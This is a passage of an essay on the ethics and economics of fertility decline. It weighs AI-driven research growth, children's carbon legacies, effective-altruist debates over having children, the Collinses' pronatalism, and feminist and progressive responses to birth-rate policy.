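The timing strengthens this conclusion. A child born now would start research around 2050. Even if the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every four months for only another 18 months and then stopped growing, it would end up about 23 times what it is today. The child would matter to research as much as Jones's original model implies only if AI progress stalled soon and stayed stalled for more than two decades, or if some essential part of the work still required people.

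### Why fertility might still matter

AI progress could stall, which would bring back Jones's problem in a milder form. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling of speed at Anthropic shows that a shortage of computing power isn't yet preventing extra AI labour from helping, but he says one could still do so later. If AI research effort stopped growing and research needed people and AI equally (a = 0.5), income would still level off. With λ = 1, it would level off at about 90% above today's level, compared with 60% without AI.

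People may also need to understand and oversee what AI produces. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood all 372 papers could do many new things with them. He thinks this is a reason to keep human understanding central. However, oversight seems to depend more on how well people are trained than on how many people there are. A world of 5 billion people could train more mathematicians than ours does.

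If AI does most of the work while people decide what it is for, more people might bring more diverse values and ideas about how to live. But that diversity also depends on how differently people live, so a billion extra people in similar circumstances might not add much.

The age of the population may matter more than its size. *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) argues that older electorates are less likely to support policies whose benefits take decades to arrive. Low fertility makes electorates older no matter how good AI becomes. And if happy lives are good in themselves, extra people are worth having even if they never discover anything.

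Forecasts of any kind may be useless beyond a certain point. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner describes three futures: AI progress slows sharply, billions of robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs, or someone builds superintelligence. He has no idea what would happen to fertility even in the robot future. People might have so much entertainment that they stopped having children, or raising children might become so cheap and enjoyable that large families became the centre of life. Yango's model, in which AI raises fertility modestly by raising incomes, applies to a much less radical change.

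Alexander agrees about the time horizon, and sees only a 5–10% chance that neither AI nor genetic engineering will transform the world by 2100. But Sumner also thinks governments shouldn't budget on the assumption that AI will make everyone rich. For the same reason, it would be unwise to dismiss low fertility entirely just because AI might make it irrelevant. Treating it as urgent would also be unwise, because its effects on research would take generations to become large.

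### A child's carbon legacy

The best-known environmental argument for having fewer children comes from *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals*, a 2009 paper by the statistician Paul Murtaugh and the climate scientist Michael Schlax. It makes each parent responsible for half of a child's emissions, a quarter of a grandchild's, and (1/2)^n of those of a descendant n generations away. It assumes that fertility will settle at 1.85 children per woman, so families shrink only slowly. On this accounting, having one child in the United States makes a parent responsible for 470 years of descendants' lives. At about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the US average in 2005, that comes to 9,441 tonnes, or 5.7 times what the parent emits in her lifetime.

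Six lifestyle changes, including driving less and buying a more efficient car, would save only 486 tonnes. The figure for a child in Bangladesh was 56 tonnes.

The American figure depends on people emitting as much in 2300 as they did in 2005. When Murtaugh and Schlax instead assumed that emissions would fall to half a tonne per person by 2100, the legacy shrank by 94%, to 562 tonnes. When they assumed that emissions per person would rise by half, it grew to 12,730 tonnes. The charity Founders Pledge later allowed for climate policy and estimated that having a child has an effect comparable to that of owning a car, according to a commenter on the essay *Against anti-natalism*.

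Another question is which emissions parents are responsible for. Murtaugh and Schlax's method counts a woman's emissions once against her, once against her parents and once against her grandparents, so adding up everyone's legacies counts the same tonne many times. In *Is climate change really a reason not to have children?*, the philosophers Sticker and Pinkert (2023) think parents are responsible for a child's emissions while the child is young, and perhaps for those an adult child can't avoid. One estimate along these lines is 45 tonnes per parent, equivalent to a return transatlantic flight every four years of the parent's life.

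That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't measure a birth's effect on the climate. That effect includes descendants' emissions, whoever is to blame for them, so the 562-tonne figure is more relevant. If we count descendants' emissions, we also have to count their discoveries and taxes.

### Population and temperature

Budolfson and colleagues compared warming in their stable and shrinking worlds using DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. They gave both worlds the same path of emissions per unit of output. By 2200, the stable world, with 6 billion more people, had warmed by 4.25°C, only 0.08°C more than the shrinking world's 4.17°C.

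A simpler calculation in the paper shows why:

all emissions ever = past emissions + E ÷ (d − g)

E is this year's emissions, d is the rate at which emissions per person fall, and g is the population growth rate. If d is 1.8% and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions equal 50 years' worth at today's rate. If the population stays constant, they equal about 56 years' worth. Past emissions also equal about 50 years' worth, so stopping the population decline raises the all-time total by only 5–6%. The effect is small because birth rates change the size of the population slowly, and emissions per person fall a long way in the meantime. Even in the full model, where fertility rises suddenly, the two populations don't differ by more than 10% until 2080.

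Karpf objects that *After the Spike* assumes the world will meet its climate targets, but the paper doesn't depend on that assumption. Warming passes 4°C in its main scenario, and in its worst case reaches 5.89°C with a shrinking population and 6.36°C with a stable one. Karpf also notes that the Musk Foundation helped to fund the research, which is relevant given Musk's views, though anyone can check the equation.

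Marginal Revolution's *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025) observes that if declining fertility changes population too slowly to affect the climate, it also won't be a major economic problem for a long while.

### What carbon leaves out

Ecological critics reply that carbon is only one way people affect nature. Emissions per person can fall to zero, but people will always need food and water. If diets and crop yields stayed the same, 90% more people in 2200 would need 90% more farmland, much of it taken from the habitat of wild species. Murtaugh told Oregon State University that his calculations were also relevant to other impacts, such as the use of fresh water. Looking only at carbon also leaves out farm animals. One commenter on *Against anti-natalism* estimates that rich countries raise 20 or more land animals per person for food each year.

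The Conversation's *How family planning could be part of the answer to climate change* warns that if everyone lived as people in rich countries do, the world would need resources for the equivalent of 105 billion people. Since the UN expects a peak of about 10 billion, most of that figure reflects consumption per person. In *The most appropriate response to falling birthrates?*, Nandita Bajaj (2026) wants governments to accept lower fertility and redesign their economies for ecological survival.

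Kuruc replies that natural resources no longer limit living standards much. Over the past 50 years, their owners have received between 2.5% and 7.5% of world income. From this he estimates that a population 1% smaller would raise income per person by only about 0.05%. Eden and Kuruc (2023) weighed this effect against innovation in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* and found that a larger population makes people richer in the long run. Kuruc adds that preventing overuse depends more on rules than on how many people there are. Tiny bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some very large populations have cleaned up their air and water.

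This is a good answer about income but a weak one about biodiversity, because Kuruc's estimate counts only resources that earn someone money, and most wild species don't. He also accepts that a fishing limit is less of a burden when fewer people share the catch, so a smaller population may make good rules easier to pass. The critics' case is stronger for the distant future than for this century, because birth rates will have little effect on how many people need feeding this century.

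Where the extra people live also matters. Henderson, Jang and colleagues (2024) find in *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure* that projected population growth reduces incomes more than even an extreme climate scenario does, and that population growth and climate change do the most damage in similar places. This can be true even if Eden and Kuruc are right about the world as a whole, because new ideas can spread everywhere, while farmland and water are mostly local.

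## Whether anyone should have children for the sake of the future

Chappell's comparison with kidney donation suggests that nobody is obliged to have a child, even if extra people would do more good than harm. The fact that having a child would be better implies a duty to have one only if we add another premise, such as the utilitarian one that people must always do whatever has the best results. We would need a further premise to conclude that the state may enforce that duty, since governments leave many duties unenforced, such as keeping a promise to a friend.

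MacAskill's comparison with charity blocks both steps, because people can praise donors without thinking that everyone else should go to prison. But governments do tax people to pay for foreign aid, so the comparison rules out punishing people for not having children while still allowing incentives to have them. Most of the political argument is about incentives, and when Cowen suggested in Conversations with Tyler that MacAskill would be fine with subsidising births, MacAskill seemed to agree.

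### Effective altruists and their own children

For people who give away much of their income, the cost of raising a child is a reason to hesitate about parenthood. In *The Immorality of Having Children*, the philosopher Stuart Rachels (2013) argues that having children is immoral because raising a child costs hundreds of thousands of dollars that would do far more good if spent on famine relief. His argument depends only on what else the money could do, not on claims that life is bad, that the planet is too full or that children can't consent to being born. Someone could therefore accept it and still expect their child to have a wonderful life.

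Rachels put direct spending on a child up to age 18 at $227,000. In *OK to Have Kids?* (2013), the effective altruist Jeff Kaufman discussed the argument using a figure of $500,000, because university and the parents' time can add a lot.

Take $300,000 as a rough present-day cost for an American child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. If we use $5,000:

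$300,000 ÷ $5,000 = 60 lives

On the total view, creating a happy life is worth about as much as saving one of the same length and quality. So a couple who would donate every dollar they would have spent raising a child would do about sixty times as much good by not having the child. If they would donate only a tenth of the money, they would save six lives. The two options are equally good if they would donate one-sixtieth, or about $280 a year for 18 years. On a person-affecting view, creating the child isn't an improvement in itself, so saving even one life would count for more.

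The calculation leaves out the child's effects on other people, good or bad. A child who grew up to earn $60,000 a year for 40 years and gave away 10% would donate $240,000, enough to save 48 lives at today's price. But few people give that much, and the money would arrive decades later, when saving a life may cost more. Rachels discusses the related objection that parents could raise their children frugally and teach them the right values.

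It also leaves out what the couple would lose by not having children. Rachels concedes in a note that some people will think it too demanding to require a gift of $227,000, but he sets that objection aside. For most people, that objection is probably decisive. A contributor to the Prindle Institute (2021) expected to be able to donate well over half of a lifetime's income, but married and planned to have children, accepting that this would mean doing less good for the poor.

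MacAskill told Cowen that he wasn't planning a family, mainly because he had never felt drawn to having one and his work already gave him a great deal of meaning. He saw having more time to do good as an extra benefit, though he also thought having a family was good and might set a useful example. He said people in general should make their own reproductive choices.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who left the longtermist movement and became one of its fiercest critics, reached the same decision for different reasons. In *Highway to Hell*, a Population Balance podcast interview, Torres cited climate change, mass extinction and dangerous new technologies, but insisted that these were personal reasons, not advice to others.

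### Raising birth rates as a cause

Effective altruists have also debated online whether donors should fund efforts to raise birth rates. Paying people to have children looks like a poor use of donations. If each extra birth takes about $300,000 in subsidies, the same money would save 60 lives, so the subsidies would do far less good even if a birth counts for as much as a life saved.

Changing a rule might be much cheaper. By one estimate, American car-seat laws prevent around 8,000 births a year. If we valued each birth at $5,000, repealing the laws would be worth $40 million a year, before counting any children who died in crashes as a result. Repeal seems worthwhile only to someone who thinks creating a person is worth as much as saving one, which many effective altruists don't believe.

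Others object that each extra person will probably eat factory-farmed animals, or that more people means more lives of extreme suffering. Extra people could also bring extinction sooner, which would directly undermine the longtermist case. Suppose progress depends on how many people have lived, and a technology that kills everyone arrives after 200 billion lives. Adding a billion people now would bring that day closer without changing the total number of lives. In this example nobody can prevent the disaster, whereas MacAskill, in his argument about stagnation, assumes that progress also brings defences. Extra people make the future safer only if they speed up defences more than threats, and nobody has good evidence about whether they do.

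Even some participants who wanted governments to pay more attention to depopulation didn't want money moved to it from AI safety, animal welfare or global poverty.

### The Collinses

Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple who used to work in venture capital, founded Pronatalist.org to campaign against what they call demographic collapse. They doubt that government payments will raise birth rates much, and put more hope in building cultures that prize large families.

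They care about which cultures survive as well as how many people there are. They think that political and moral outlooks are partly genetic, so groups that have few children will gradually disappear, along with their values, including support for gay rights and women's education. Torres answers in the Population Balance interview that many Germans of Torres's age had Nazi grandparents and are not Nazis. Twin studies do find some genetic influence on political attitudes, but attitudes in Germany changed much faster than genetic change could explain.

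The Collinses' best-known calculation is that if each of their descendants has at least eight children, then after eleven generations the family will outnumber everyone alive today. The arithmetic is right, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion, but the plan works only if every descendant follows it. If four in five dropped out in each generation, only 1.6¹¹, or about 176 people, would still be following it in the eleventh generation.

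Most of what outsiders know about the Collinses' private views comes from *Breed or Die*, an undercover investigation by the British anti-racism group HOPE not hate. The couple used genetic screening to choose the embryos that became their third and fourth children, and gave predicted IQ priority over the risk of disease. Malcolm told the undercover reporter that although they tell journalists otherwise, "in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He later said he meant that their marketing has to reach elites before it can reach anyone else. But he had also told the reporter that the people in this narrow network "are also the people we want having kids", which is harder to explain as a remark about marketing.

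Malcolm also believes that the population's average IQ is falling, and cited a study that found American university students score lower now than in 1939. HOPE not hate point out that the study itself attributes the lower scores to rising university attendance. About 10% of young Americans went to university in 1940 and about 60% go now, so the average student is less exceptional.

The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* describes "strong links" between pronatalism and effective altruism. The best evidence of such links for the Collinses is a $482,000 grant to Pronatalist.org, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) recommended that Jaan Tallinn make. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds a lot of work on existential risk. The grant was about 5% of the roughly $9.5 million recommended. Six people advised on the round,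 and the fund says its process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the grant is weak evidence of what the other advisers thought, and weaker evidence of what effective altruists in general think.

The Collinses have also tried to win influence in the effective altruism movement. On his forum profile, Malcolm Collins calls himself "a long-time EA" and says he wants to preserve the kind of people who become effective altruists. In November 2022, after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost much of its funding, Simone texted a journalist that their faction was now 100 times more likely to become a dominant one.

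But when the couple proposed demographic collapse as a cause to work on, in a post on effective altruists' main online forum, readers voted it down heavily. Some commenters objected to the post's genetic determinism and its treatment of homosexuality, and one said they wanted nothing to do with a faction focused on genetic improvement and Western birth rates. Others defended pronatalism in general, or worried about making the subject taboo.

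The events in the undercover report mostly connect the Collinses to conservatives and the far right. They spoke at the 2023 Natal Conference in Austin, whose organiser belonged to a far-right Mormon movement and whose guests included the white nationalist Jared Taylor. Malcolm said he hadn't known Taylor would be there, and that racists won't change their minds if nobody exposes them to other ideas. In *An Unholy Alliance*, the journalist Gaby Del Valle describes conference speakers who hoped to build "high fertility subcultures" that would outnumber everyone else.

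### Does the total view make pronatalism follow?

Torres thinks the problem is longtermism itself, not just the people associated with it. Longtermists hold that bringing someone into a decent life can benefit that person. On this view, we can increase the amount of wellbeing in the world by improving existing people's lives or by creating new people. Utilitarians must choose whichever adds more, and since the future could contain vastly more people than the present, that will usually be creating people. Torres sums this up as the claim that if a person with a good life could exist, then that person should exist. Critics often add that such a view treats people as containers that matter only for the wellbeing they hold.

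In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Torres and the philosopher Rupert Read use the repugnant conclusion to criticize MacAskill. They think his view implies that adding 20,000 people with a happiness of 1 is better than doubling the happiness of 100 people who are already at 100. His low critical level avoids this result, but not a similar one in which the added people are slightly happier.

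Another reply to Torres is that moving from "could" to "should" requires the premise that people must always maximise the good. MacAskill, who compromises between moral theories, told Cowen that he isn't a utilitarian. Even a strict utilitarian wouldn't usually have to become a parent. Rachels's argument relies on the same kind of reasoning, and on the figures above it implies that a couple who would otherwise donate the money should use it to save 60 lives rather than have a child. If they thought that reducing extinction risk did even more good, they would have still less reason to spend the money on a child.

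Critics object that the total view treats people as containers for wellbeing. Its defenders reply that they value wellbeing because it is good for the people who have it. This reply is convincing for people who already exist, but less convincing for people who might never exist, since there is nobody yet for the wellbeing to be good for.

Part of Torres's objection still holds. On the total view, a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh a woman's wish not to be pregnant. MacAskill avoids this result by giving weight to other moral views, including those that recognise rights. Women's protection therefore depends on those other views, and feminist critics have good reason to ask how secure it is.

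### Feminist objections

Reproductive justice is a framework based on the rights to have children, not to have them, and to raise them in safe conditions. These rights are a reason not to pressure people either to have children or to avoid having them. Del Valle recalls that in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who feared overpopulation, called for both voluntary and forced sterilisation and for luxury taxes on cribs and nappies.

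One problem with asking people to have children for humanity's sake is that the burden falls mainly on women. In *Pronatalism*, an interview in the feminist journal Signs, Nandita Bajaj defines pronatalism as cultural and institutional pressure on people, "primarily women", to have children. Everyone benefits from the taxes and ideas on MacAskill's list, but the mother goes through the pregnancy, takes the medical risk and often loses earnings.

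Some women would also have to do far more than others. If a third of women have no children and a third have two, the remaining third must average 4.3 children for the population to replace itself. Paid leave and free childcare can spread the financial cost, and fathers can do more of the work, but the women would still have to go through the pregnancies themselves.

Critics also fear that people who start by worrying about how many children are born will end up worrying about who has them. Schliesser writes that population ethics encourages "an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices", and points out that pioneers of modern statistics such as Galton, Pearson and Fisher were deeply involved in eugenics. Del Valle describes how American social scientists around 1900 warned of Anglo-Saxon "race suicide" as immigrants arrived from southern and eastern Europe.

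MacAskill opposes bans on abortion and contraception, but Schliesser thinks this leaves a large gap, because a government could respect both rights and still favour the parents whose children it expected to become taxpayers and inventors. The worry has some basis in longtermist writing. Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist, argued in his doctoral dissertation, which Torres cites, that saving a life in a rich country may matter more than saving one in a poor country because it does more to shape the future. He was assuming other things were equal, and in practice saving a life costs far less in a poor country. But if children are valued for what they contribute, people will naturally ask which children will contribute most.

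A commenter on Schliesser's post replied that environmental ethics doesn't create an unhealthy interest in what other people buy. Any subject that deals with the effects of private choices can become intrusive, but it doesn't have to. The reply is a fair defense of population ethics as a subject, but Schliesser's warning has often been right about political movements, and the Collinses are a current example. A sensible safeguard would be to give every child the same support, whoever the parents are.

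Some also fear that incentives will turn into pressure. Reason (2025) reports that Donald Trump issued an order in February 2025 seeking ways to make IVF cheaper, and in July signed a budget law that puts $1,000 into a savings account for each baby born from 2025 to 2028. In Ms. Magazine's *'Progressive Pronatalism' Is an Oxymoron* (2025), Bajaj objects that the same law cut food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. She thinks such bonuses encourage women to treat their reproductive choices as "currency".

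A thousand dollars is about a third of one percent of what a child costs, so it won't pressure many people by itself. Larger payments raise a harder question, which Cowen put to MacAskill, of whether a subsidy for births is just a tax on not having them. If 100 households split the cost of paying $10,000 to each of the 40 that have a baby, every household pays $4,000, so each household with a baby gains $6,000 and each of the others loses $4,000.

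Paying people to have children transfers money from childless people to families, but so do public schools, and few people call those coercive. It matters more whether someone who refuses the payment can still live decently. A payment on top of a secure income gives a woman another option. But if a government cuts general support and offers money only to those who have another baby, a poor woman may have little choice.

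Some pronatalists want much more than payments. *Breed or Die* describes a proposal in *Aporia* magazine to raise birth rates by banning academic scholarships for women and ending no-fault divorce.

### Progressive pronatalism

Spears and Geruso reject coercion in *After the Spike*. They want the population to stabilise because people freely choose larger families, in societies that make parenthood easier. The sociologist James Hughes proposes a more detailed programme, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He wants child allowances, generous parental leave, and free childcare, healthcare, school lunches and higher education, and he rules out any restriction on reproductive freedom.

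Hughes starts from longtermism but keeps little of it. He thinks we know so little about the distant future that the weight we give to our effects should fall steadily over time, reaching zero by 2100. Counting only people alive today, he calculates that a benefit in 2035 should matter about six times as much as the same benefit in 2080. Including people born later this century lowers the ratio to about four. He supports more births because slower population decline would make it easier to look after the old and keep the economy healthy over the next few decades.

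This avoids astronomical numbers of future people, but it also weakens the case for births. A baby born in 2035 won't start work until the late 2050s, and by then Hughes's discount has removed much of the value of that person's contributions. Hughes also thinks automation could support an ageing population with fewer workers.

He admits that financial incentives in countries from Denmark to Japan have had only small effects on birth rates, and he doubts that fertility will return to replacement level this century. He suspects that no country has yet offered enough. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because whenever a larger payment fails, anyone can say that it was still too small.

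Bajaj considers "progressive pronatalism" an oxymoron. In Ms. Magazine, she argues that governments should support people's choices whether or not they have children, and that progressives who offer services in return for births accept the idea that women owe society babies. She sees falling birth rates as a sign of women's growing freedom and as good for the planet. She also attacks Spears for being a longtermist and for founding his research group with $10 million from Elon Musk, though neither affects whether free childcare would help parents.

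Hughes and Bajaj may disagree more about the purpose of policy than about its content. Spectre's *Non-natalism* (2026) defines pronatalism as the belief that birth rates are too low and that policy must raise them. By that definition, free childcare isn't pronatalist if its purpose is to help parents and children. If a country introduced Hughes's whole programme and births didn't rise, a government that only wanted more babies would scrap it and try something else, perhaps something harsher. Hughes would have good reason to keep it because he also wants every child to flourish, but that reason wouldn't depend on his pronatalism.

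He uses the word anyway because he thinks that, as more people worry about falling birth rates, progressives who refuse to discuss them will leave the subject to reactionaries. Bajaj fears that progressives who join the discussion will make the reactionaries' alarm respectable. Both dangers are real, and which is greater probably depends on the country. But many people in rich countries have fewer children than they would like, and helping them is compatible with reproductive justice, which includes the right to have children. Helping them doesn't require a birth-rate target, or require anyone to have a child for the sake of the future.
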